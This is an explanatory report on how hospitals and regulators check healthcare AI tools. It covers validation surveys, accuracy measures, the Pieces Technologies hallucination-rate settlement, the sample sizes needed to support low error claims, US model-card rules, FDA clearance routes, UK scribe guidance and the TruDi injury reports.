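# Deploying AI in healthcare without independent verification: vendor claims, clinician oversight and cross-checking

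## The AI tools healthcare uses and who checks them

Healthcare organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, help read scans, write clinical notes, and deal with bills and insurers. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals and found that 81% used some kind of AI. About 69% used predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as a readmission, and 77% used generative AI, which writes new text. Use of generative AI connected to the hospital's record system rose to 61% in 2025, from 31.5% a year earlier in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025).

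Among the hospitals using AI in 2025, 88% had tools from a third-party company, and 75% had tools from the firm that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds charts, orders and test results. About half had built or adapted some tools themselves. A hospital that buys a tool usually starts with a vendor claim, meaning the seller's statement about the tool's accuracy, safety or benefit. Testing that claim takes patient data and the time of domain experts (people trained in the work the tool does, such as physicians, nurses, pharmacists or medical coders). Hospitals differ greatly in how much data and expert time they use for testing.

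### Five kinds of tool

Hospitals have used risk scores for decades, and 70% now use AI to predict risks for inpatients. A typical example is the Deterioration Index from Epic, the largest US health record vendor, which estimates the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. If the score stays low while a patient declines, staff get no prompt to check on them. A high score for a stable patient is a false alarm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the consequences of false alarms as unnecessary tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff who tire of alerts and stop reacting to them.

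AI also runs inside medical devices and image-reading software. About 55% of hospitals use it to help interpret scans, and if it misses a tumour, the radiologist's report may omit it too. Errors can affect patients more directly during surgery. The TruDi Navigation System assists surgeons who operate on the sinuses, so a wrong position on the screen can lead to a wrong movement of the instrument. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the manufacturer added AI to the device in 2021. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 patients were reportedly injured. These counts are not adjusted for how many operations used the device, and the FDA does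 not collect such reports to establish cause. According to Patsnap Synapse, the maker, Integra, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the device or its AI to any injury.

The most common AI tool in US hospitals is the AI scribe, such as Nuance DAX Copilot, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In 2025, 73% of hospitals used one. Related tools write discharge summaries (34% of hospitals) or condense a patient's chart for the next nursing shift (33%). These tools make two kinds of errors. A hallucination is a statement that the source does not support, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the text leaves out. Either error can remain in the record for months before it causes harm. For example, if a physician signs a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient may be harmed when another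 doctor relies on that note to prescribe.

Hospital staff can use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without the hospital buying or installing anything. ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, ranked their misuse first among health technology hazards for 2026 (*Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*). ECRI's staff asked one chatbot whether a return electrode, the pad that carries current back out of the body during electrosurgery, could go over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said it could, but following that advice would put the patient at risk of burns. The only person who checks such an answer is the one who asked, and they presumably asked because they were unsure. ECRI deliberately left out chatbots designed for health use, such as OpenEvidence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health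 technology hazards for 2026*, so a buyer can learn little about those products from ECRI's examples.

Hospitals also use AI for billing and coverage. Around 45% use it to suggest billing codes from the chart, and 30% use it to draft prior authorisations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. Insurers have their own tools, and Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, described a well-known failure of one to the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025). An insurer wanted to find very sick patients who needed extra support, but its algorithm predicted their costs rather than how sick they were. Black patients often have less access to care, so less is spent on them. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended the same help.

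Nobody in that case received a wrong diagnosis, which is partly why such errors are hard to see. Scheduling software can do similar damage. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a tool that predicted missed appointments, partly from ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked the slots of patients likely to miss theirs. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided to offer the patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare.

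### Measuring accuracy

The table below uses 1,000 people to illustrate the usual measures for tools that flag patients. Its numbers are scaled down from a study of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the chance of death within a year. Researchers ran the index on 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, and Patel and colleagues include the results in their review. The table counts everyone who scored above a cut-off of 15 as flagged.

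| | Died within a year | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 117 | 132 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 856 | 868 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 15 of 27, or 56%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 856 of 973, or 88%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have, or go on to develop, the condition, here 15 of 132, or 11%. (The study's own figures for sensitivity and PPV are a point higher because the table rounds to whole people.) A tool with a specificity of 88% can still be wrong about nearly nine in ten of the people it flags, because survivors outnumber deaths by 36 to 1. Here it flags 12% of survivors, which is 117 people, and 15 of the patients who died.

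Each hospital has to choose its own cut-off. Raising it can make a smaller share of alerts false, but the index then misses more cases. At a cut-off of 45, the index's PPV in the same study rose to 22%, but its sensitivity fell to 23%.

Sellers often quote a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The End-of-Life Care Index had an AUROC of 0.82 in this study. That figure is the same at either cut-off because AUROC measures only how well the tool ranks patients. A ward therefore cannot use it to predict how many false alarms to expect, or to check the tool's calibration, which is whether one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% actually die.

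PPV also depends on how common the outcome is among the patients. Researchers at Stanford tested the index on 1,283 adults with metastatic cancer, 23% of whom had the outcome. With the cut-off at 45, specificity was only 70%, compared with 98% in the older adults, but PPV was higher, at 38%, because deaths were far more common.

### Four meanings of "validated"

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that researchers use the word "validation" inconsistently and that readers may mistake a "validated" model for one approved for clinical use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) also object to the term in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. When a brochure describes a tool as validated, a buyer needs to know who tested it and on which patients.

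The company that sells an AI tool is often the one that checks it. Epic tested its End-of-Life Care Index at three sites and reported a combined AUROC of 0.89. Such figures can mislead a buyer even when reported honestly. Collins and colleagues warn that a model will often look excellent on the data used to develop it and do much worse on separate data, even from the same population.

"Validated" may also mean that a regulator has cleared the tool. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 medical devices that use AI. Clearance lets a company market a device for a stated use, but it does not mean anyone has measured how the device performs in the buyer's hospital. Many of the tools described above never go through this process. General chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, and Nong told Tradeoffs that billing and scheduling software has no comparable oversight.

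A third possibility is that outside researchers have tested the tool and published what they found. Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 such studies of Epic's scores and pooled the results wherever a score had more than one study. The End-of-Life Care Index had an independent AUROC of 0.76, well below Epic's 0.89, and the company's sepsis model also fell below its advertised range. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80. But that 0.79 is an average, and in one study of seven hospitals the same index ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, so a vendor claim that is accurate on average may still be wrong for a particular hospital.

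The remaining check is local validation, which means measuring a tool's performance on the patients, records and workflow of the organisation that will use it. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals, at a minimum, to run a new score in silent mode first, using live data but hiding the output from the staff who treat patients. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, tells hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known failure modes, then compare performance in use with the vendor's figures. Hospitals have to repeat local validation because a tool's performance can drift, or change over time, as patients, practice, data or the software change.

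### How often buyers test

The most-cited figures come from Nong and colleagues (2025) in *Health Affairs*. They analysed responses from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's information technology survey, collected between March and August 2023. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the vendor of their electronic health record system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had done the same for bias, meaning that a tool works worse for some groups of patients than for others.

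According to a breakdown by ONC, the federal health information technology office that funds the survey, 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2023 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, but 63% had tested most or all of them. The gap was wider for bias, with 73% having tested at least some models and 44% most or all. A hospital that had tested two of its twenty models would count towards the larger figure and could truthfully say that it tests its AI.

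By 2024 the stricter figures had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. One person answered for each hospital, typically the chief information officer, and 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" on bias. Everson and colleagues used a somewhat larger group of hospitals from the same survey and got 66% for accuracy and 53% for bias. They also found that about a third of hospitals using predictive AI neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after they went live.

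A newer survey gives much more reassuring figures, but its sample was tiny. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) summarises interviews by KLAS Research, which rates healthcare software, and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large Pennsylvania hospital system. More than 90% of the organisations used third-party AI and 92% said they evaluated it before deployment, but only 44% had a dedicated data platform or other environment to test it in. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers* reports 27 respondents, and the 44% is 11 people out of 25. UPMC also has an interest in the result, since it promotes its own AI testing platform, Ahavi, on the page that announces the survey.

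Some of the difference between 61% in 2023 and 92% in 2026 may be real improvement, but more of it probably comes from how the question was asked. Nong and colleagues counted tests on a hospital's own data, while the UPMC respondents could count almost anything as testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* lists what they described: formal test cases run with the vendor, limited pilots, trials in a copy of the record system, and dual coding, in which staff compare the tool's billing codes with a human coder's. Running the vendor's test cases shows that the software does what the vendor expects on cases the vendor may have picked, while dual coding on local charts compares it with a domain expert, but both count as a "yes". Some leaders also said that AI embedded in a vendor's platform was hard to test or to run on their own data.

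Responsibility inside hospitals is just as uneven. In ONC's 2024 figures, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, and 74% named more than one body. Nong interviewed leaders at 13 well-funded academic medical centres and found arrangements ranging from a standing committee that reviewed every tool to a single person who decided alone. In a University of Minnesota statement, Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

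Nong does not think the survey shows major clinical danger, because hospitals already have quality and legal teams overseeing clinical care. She worries more about administrative software, and hospitals were less likely to evaluate their billing models than their clinical ones. The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked about testing only for predictive models, so they don't show what share of hospitals nationwide test AI scribes, which most US hospitals now use.

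## Reading a vendor's accuracy claim

Before testing a tool, a buyer can learn a lot from the vendor's accuracy figure by asking how the company arrived at it. The figure depends on what counted as an error, whether errors were counted per sentence, per note or per patient, how many outputs were checked, and which hospitals they came from. Changing one of these choices can change the figure tenfold, even if the software stays the same.

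An accuracy figure can be true but misleading because of the unit it counts. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises 99% accuracy because 99% of the statements in its AI tool's summaries are correct. If each summary holds 20 statements and errors fall at random, about 18% of summaries contain at least one error. If a hospital stay produces 14 summaries, 94% of patients have an error somewhere in their record. Real errors tend to cluster, because a mistake in Monday's summary often reappears in Tuesday's, so the true percentages would be lower.

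Definitions vary too. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a Texas settlement used "hallucination" for output that is "incorrect or misleading", which is not the same as output that the source does not support. A statement can be incorrect but supported, as when the AI repeats a diabetes diagnosis that the chart lists by mistake, or correct but unsupported, as when it guesses rightly that a patient smokes. A vendor that counts only false or unsupported statements will also miss omissions.

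Many vendors also grade errors by severity and advertise only the rate of the worst ones. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, proposed a way to classify errors in AI summaries, but companies are free to write their own. Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, counts "unsupported claims" and defines its own terms in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. A buyer therefore can't compare two companies' "severe" or "major" error rates without reading both definitions.

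### The Pieces Technologies claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment inside the electronic health record. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These are the same number written in two ways, so a reader cannot tell from them how a critical error differs from a severe one. The "1 per 100,000" figure also has no unit.

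The company's claimed error rate had been 100 times higher a year earlier. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written 1 million summaries for more than 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000. The announcement's subheading gave the same rate as a decimal, "<.001". Adding a percent sign to that figure turns it into 1 in 100,000, the rate the company claimed a year later. The improvement may have been real, since chief executive Ruben Amarasingham said in 2023 that the error rate was improving rapidly and was on track to fall below 1 in 1 million summaries. But a buyer who had seen both figures would have had good reason to ask what changed.

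In the announcement, Pieces said it guaranteed the rate by contract but explained only loosely how it had achieved this. The company credited contextual modelling, "collaborative and adversarial AI", automated prompt engineering and human-in-the-loop supervision, in which people oversee the software's work. People therefore helped to produce the low rate, although Pieces called the summaries "autonomously written". A hospital would need to know whether those people corrected errors before the errors were counted, and whether they would do the same for its own patients' summaries. Pieces also customised the output for each customer, so one hospital's rate is a weaker guide to another's.

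Pieces did not define "severe" in the announcement or identify the reviewers. It gave the number of summaries generated, one million, but not the number checked. Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer of Houston Methodist Sugar Land, cited clinicians' low edit rate as a sign of quality. But clinicians edit only the errors they notice and bother to fix, so the rate can be low because the summaries are good or because clinicians read them in a hurry.

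The company also compared its rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. This compares a rate per summary with a rate per record. At 0.1%, a million summaries could include up to 1,000 with a severe error, and if each belonged to a different patient, 1 patient in 72 (1.4%) would be affected. That is still lower than 10%, but by a factor of about seven instead of a hundred.

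In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. Paxton's office alleged that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Pieces paid nothing but signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise about future conduct.

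Under the assurance, Pieces must clearly disclose what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes an alternative, in which an independent auditor substantiates the metrics. Pieces must also tell customers more explicitly how to use its products and how they could cause harm. This matters because Pieces had marketed the software as drafting notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year.

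Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General's Office accused the company of "a series of false and misleading statements" about accuracy and safety. Pieces said the release misrepresented the agreement, which it said focused solely on the hallucination rate. No court weighed the evidence, so the settlement does not establish the true rate. Its terms are still a useful model for buyers, because outsiders need either the definition and method behind such a figure or an auditor who has seen them to judge it.

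### How many summaries the claim needs

Even with a perfect definition, a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate, as the rule of three shows. Let *p* be the true share of summaries with a severe error. If a reviewer reads *n* summaries, drawn randomly and independently, the chance that none has a severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) for small *p*. If the reviewer finds none, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

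A hospital that reads 100 summaries and finds no severe errors has shown only that the severe-error rate is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, reviewers need to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If they find one, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of summaries read, and they need to read about 474,000 in total.

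At five minutes each, reading 300,000 summaries would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Five minutes may be too little, though. Clinical Trials Arena reported that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, the job would take 460,000 hours. Mendel has an interest in manual review looking slow, since the team went on to use the company's software to detect hallucinations. Looking only for severe errors should also be quicker than labelling everything, so the actual time is probably somewhere between 25,000 and 460,000 hours.

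Both estimates assume that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only a share *s*, they will see errors at a rate *sp*, and a clean sample shows only that *p* is below about 3/(*sn*). The table gives how many summaries reviewers would have to read without finding a severe error to support the claim of 1 in 100,000.

| Share of severe errors caught | Summaries needed | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 92 minutes each |
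|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | 25,000 | 460,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | 31,250 | 575,000 |
| 50% | 600,000 | 50,000 | 920,000 |
| 20% | 1,500,000 | 125,000 | 2,300,000 |

A vendor can estimate *s* by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. It can also save time by having software screen every summary and asking clinicians to read only the flagged ones, but then an error goes uncounted if either the software or the clinicians miss it. If the software catches 80% of severe errors and the clinicians recognise 80% of those, together they catch 64%, and the vendor has to put about 469,000 summaries through the process.

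Pieces had enough summaries to review, but expert time is scarce. By the time of the settlement, its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, and reviewing 300,000 would cover under 6% of them. The summaries may also not be independent, because the first million came from about 72,000 patients, roughly 14 each, and a false statement about a patient can carry over from one summary to the next. In the extreme case, where a patient's summaries are either all right or all wrong, a million clean summaries count as only 72,000 independent ones. The bound is then 1 in 24,000, which is too weak to support the advertised rate even if reviewers read every summary and miss no errors.

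The 2023 claim was much easier to support. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean summaries, or 250 hours of review at five minutes each, which a vendor or a large hospital group could manage. A believable claim might be that two physicians who do not work for the company compared 3,000 randomly chosen summaries from two hospitals with the charts and found two severe errors, under a published definition. The observed rate would be 0.07%, with an upper bound of 0.21%. A buyer could check that claim, although it would look far worse in an advertisement than 1 in 100,000.

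### What US rules make vendors disclose

US health-record rules have given buyers some of this information, though only for certain tools. The rules belong to a voluntary federal certification programme for health software run by ONC. More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover:

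- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- the plan for maintaining and monitoring it

Developers must also apply risk management to these tools. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, and people in the field often call them a "model card".

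The duty applies only to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that buys a separate product from another firm may get no such list. The developer also fills in the performance figures itself, so a model card is still a vendor claim. But it includes the method, and a hospital can later compare the figures with its own results.

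As of early December 2026, even the model-card duty is about to end. ONC proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one that contains this duty. After public comment it removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the plan to drop the model card. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026 and takes effect on December 28, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Until then, developers still owe their customers the 31 attributes. The risk-management duty ends on the same day, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the obligation to keep the attributes up to date ends with it.

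ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of commenters on the model-card proposal opposed it. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. That seems the better argument, since few people would expect a doctor on shift to look up how a sepsis model was trained. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. Consumer protection law still applies to advertising, as the Pieces case shows, but in that case the state acted after hospitals had started using the software.

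### Questions for the vendor

From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises writing them into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every model update. For tools that generate text, the questions below cover more than the federal list did.

| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| What counts as an error, and what makes one severe? | The vendor has no written definition, or will not share it. |
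| Does the figure include omissions? | It does not, and the vendor has never measured them. |
| Is the rate per sentence, per note or per patient? | Nobody at the company can say. |
| Who looked for errors, and what did they compare the text with? | The count comes from user complaints or edits, or the reviewers never saw the source. |
| How many outputs did they examine, and how did they choose them? | The vendor offers only the number generated, or picked the examples by hand. |
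| What share of planted errors did the reviewers find? | Nobody has tested this, and the vendor claims a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. |
| Did anyone correct the outputs before the count? | Someone did, and the buyer will not get the same service. |
| Which hospitals and which version of the software does the figure describe? | It comes only from the data used to build the tool, or from an older version. |
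| May the hospital repeat the measurement on its own records? | The contract forbids it. |

Buyers often ask other hospitals for references, and should find out whether those hospitals have a financial stake in the vendor. About a week before the Texas settlement, Pieces announced a $25 million funding round in which two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, were prominent investors.

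A small sample can be acceptable if the vendor claims no more than it supports. A company that found no severe errors in 200 summaries can say that its severe error rate is probably below 1.5%, and a hospital can decide whether that is good enough for a first trial with close review. If the company advertises "zero hallucinations" based on those 200 summaries, the hospital should ask for more evidence before signing a contract.

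## What a regulator's clearance does and does not show

A vendor with little accuracy data may still be able to advertise that the FDA has cleared its product. For most AI devices, clearance means the FDA found the device comparable to one already on sale.

### Clearance by comparison

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that 97.1% of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024 had come through the 510(k) route. In this route, the maker picks a similar device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and has to show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, the agency first checks that the two devices have the same intended use.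 If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

The maker can often show this without patient data, and by law the FDA may not demand more evidence than it needs. The agency may ask for clinical data if the new device is for a different disease or group of patients, if its technology differs, if other tests are not enough, or if a new risk has been found in the predicate. Clinical data can include medical records or published studies of a comparable device, so the maker does not always have to run a trial of its own product.

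The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, pointed out in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) that makers of AI devices cite predicates that had no AI. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. Only 24 of the 903 devices took the more demanding route required for those with no close equivalent.

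The FDA's public summaries mention a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). They state that there was no study for 218 (24%) and are unclear about the other 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials, and the summaries don't give the design for about half. A buyer could find a sensitivity figure for 183 devices, a fifth of the total.

Evidence that these devices improve patient outcomes is even rarer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials and found three whose trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Three is probably an undercount, because they took the trial registrations from links on the FDA's summary pages. Windecker and colleagues had also counted 53 prospective studies in a smaller set of devices. But even if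 the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the 1,357 devices would have no such evidence.

Clearance still involves some outside scrutiny. The FDA said in a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that listed devices had passed a "focused review" of safety and effectiveness, including whether their studies covered suitably diverse patients. Former staff told Reuters the agency's AI scientists used to try to "break" the algorithms by testing them in varied clinical situations. About 15 of the 40 people in that unit left in early 2025 during government cuts, and some reviewers' workloads have since nearly doubled. The US health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before.

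### Software that escapes device review

Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's hands in 2016, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a product has to meet all four of these conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
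- it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

Software that reads X-rays is therefore a device, however carefully a radiologist checks it.

The FDA reissued its interpretation of these conditions on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease counted as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA has deleted that statement and now lists several risk scores under "enforcement discretion". The FDA is choosing not to regulate these products, but it does not concede that the law exempts them and could later decide to regulate them. One example is a score that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same score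 predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would need FDA review. The FDA has not said where it draws the line between these two cases.

The agency applied the same tolerance to software that gives a single recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate", a term it did not define. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that software may now draft a report summary and suggest a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided it does not analyse the scan. Vendors can also give clinicians a shorter explanation of how the software works. Tools for time-critical decisions still count as medical devices.

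The law firm Covington does not see a fundamental shift toward deregulation, while Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. The legal test has not changed, but hospitals are now more likely to be offered risk scores that no regulator has examined. The safeguard is that a clinician can review the basis for each recommendation. A physician can see that a score used the patient's blood pressure and smoking history and judge whether that makes sense, but only a test on many patients can show how often the score is wrong.

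The guidance does not mention AI, although the FDA announced it as an AI measure. By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices, none of which used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has published a discussion paper on how to test and monitor devices that use generative AI, with comments due by October 19 (FDA, 2026). The agency has previously signalled that software for clinical documentation is administrative support, which would leave a basic AI scribe outside device review. Covington considers the status of more capable documentation tools unclear.

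### AI scribes in the UK and the EU

British regulators have been more explicit about AI scribes. On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which covers England, Wales and Scotland. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters, or suggests billing and diagnostic codes for conditions someone named aloud, and a clinician reviews the result. It becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself.

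The maker's advertising can also determine whether a product counts as a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises consultations becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The same scribe would not be a device without that claim. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its maker promotes diagnostic features elsewhere. A vendor can therefore avoid device regulation by claiming less, and whether a product is regulated as a device does not show how accurate it is.

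The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported in August 2026 that 27 scribes were in use in the NHS in England, outside device regulation, and that patients had found errors in their notes. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objected that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the NHS's list of scribe suppliers. Registration brought them under device law, but only devices in Class IIa and above need a certificate from an outside body, so the old rule did not guarantee independent testing either.

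On the day the MHRA guidance came out, NHS England told hospital boards in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) that they remain responsible for safe use and should secure contractual rights to monitor a scribe's performance, including when the vendor updates the AI model. Staff must check each output before relying on it. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates object that this requires clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

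The MHRA's guidance does not determine a scribe's regulatory status in the EU, or in Northern Ireland, where the EU's medical device regulation applies. The EU classifies devices by risk under different rules, so a vendor has to establish its product's status separately in each market. European buyers also have less public information to check, since Windecker and colleagues found no public EU list of AI devices comparable to the FDA's.

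### What the TruDi reports can prove

Once a device is on the market, regulators depend heavily on reports of problems. The TruDi sinus-surgery system had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. The FDA had received eight reports about the system before the change, and at least 100 more between then and November 2025. Most of the 10 or more reported injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull, and two others reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

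Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not verify the claims. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, denies any causal link and says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. The same surgeon performed both operations, so even if the courts accepted the patients' accounts, the two cases would be weak evidence of how often the system fails elsewhere.

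The rise in reports could reflect more operations. If surgeons used TruDi 4,000 times before the change and 50,000 times after it, both periods would have 2 reports per 1,000 operations. If they used it only 8,000 times after the change, the rate would have risen to 12.5 per 1,000. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, the reports often lack detail, and many incidents may go unreported. Publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report problems they otherwise wouldn't have.

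A report can also look different once someone investigates it. Reuters found 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems with how the data appeared on screen. This is the company's own assessment, and it declined to explain every case in full, but an outsider with only the original reports could not have distinguished a missed rhythm from a display problem.

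To find out whether the AI made TruDi less safe, investigators would need the number of operations performed with each software version and a record of whether the surgeon used the AI features. They could then compare complication rates for similar patients and the same surgeons before and after the AI was added. For individual injuries, they would need the system's logs and scans showing the instrument's actual position, to measure how far it was from the position shown on the screen.

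FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) documents a fault in software version 2.3.1, which could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The error could lead to a fluid leak, visual impairment or damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told hospitals in September 2023 to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The recall covered 141 units, and the FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change". The fault shows that a cleared device can put an instrument in the wrong place on the screen, and that a buyer needs to know which software version the device is running. It is not evidence for either patient's claim about AI, because AI does not appear in the notice and both lawsuits concern operations that used a balloon to widen the sinuses.

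### Recalls and missing clinical studies

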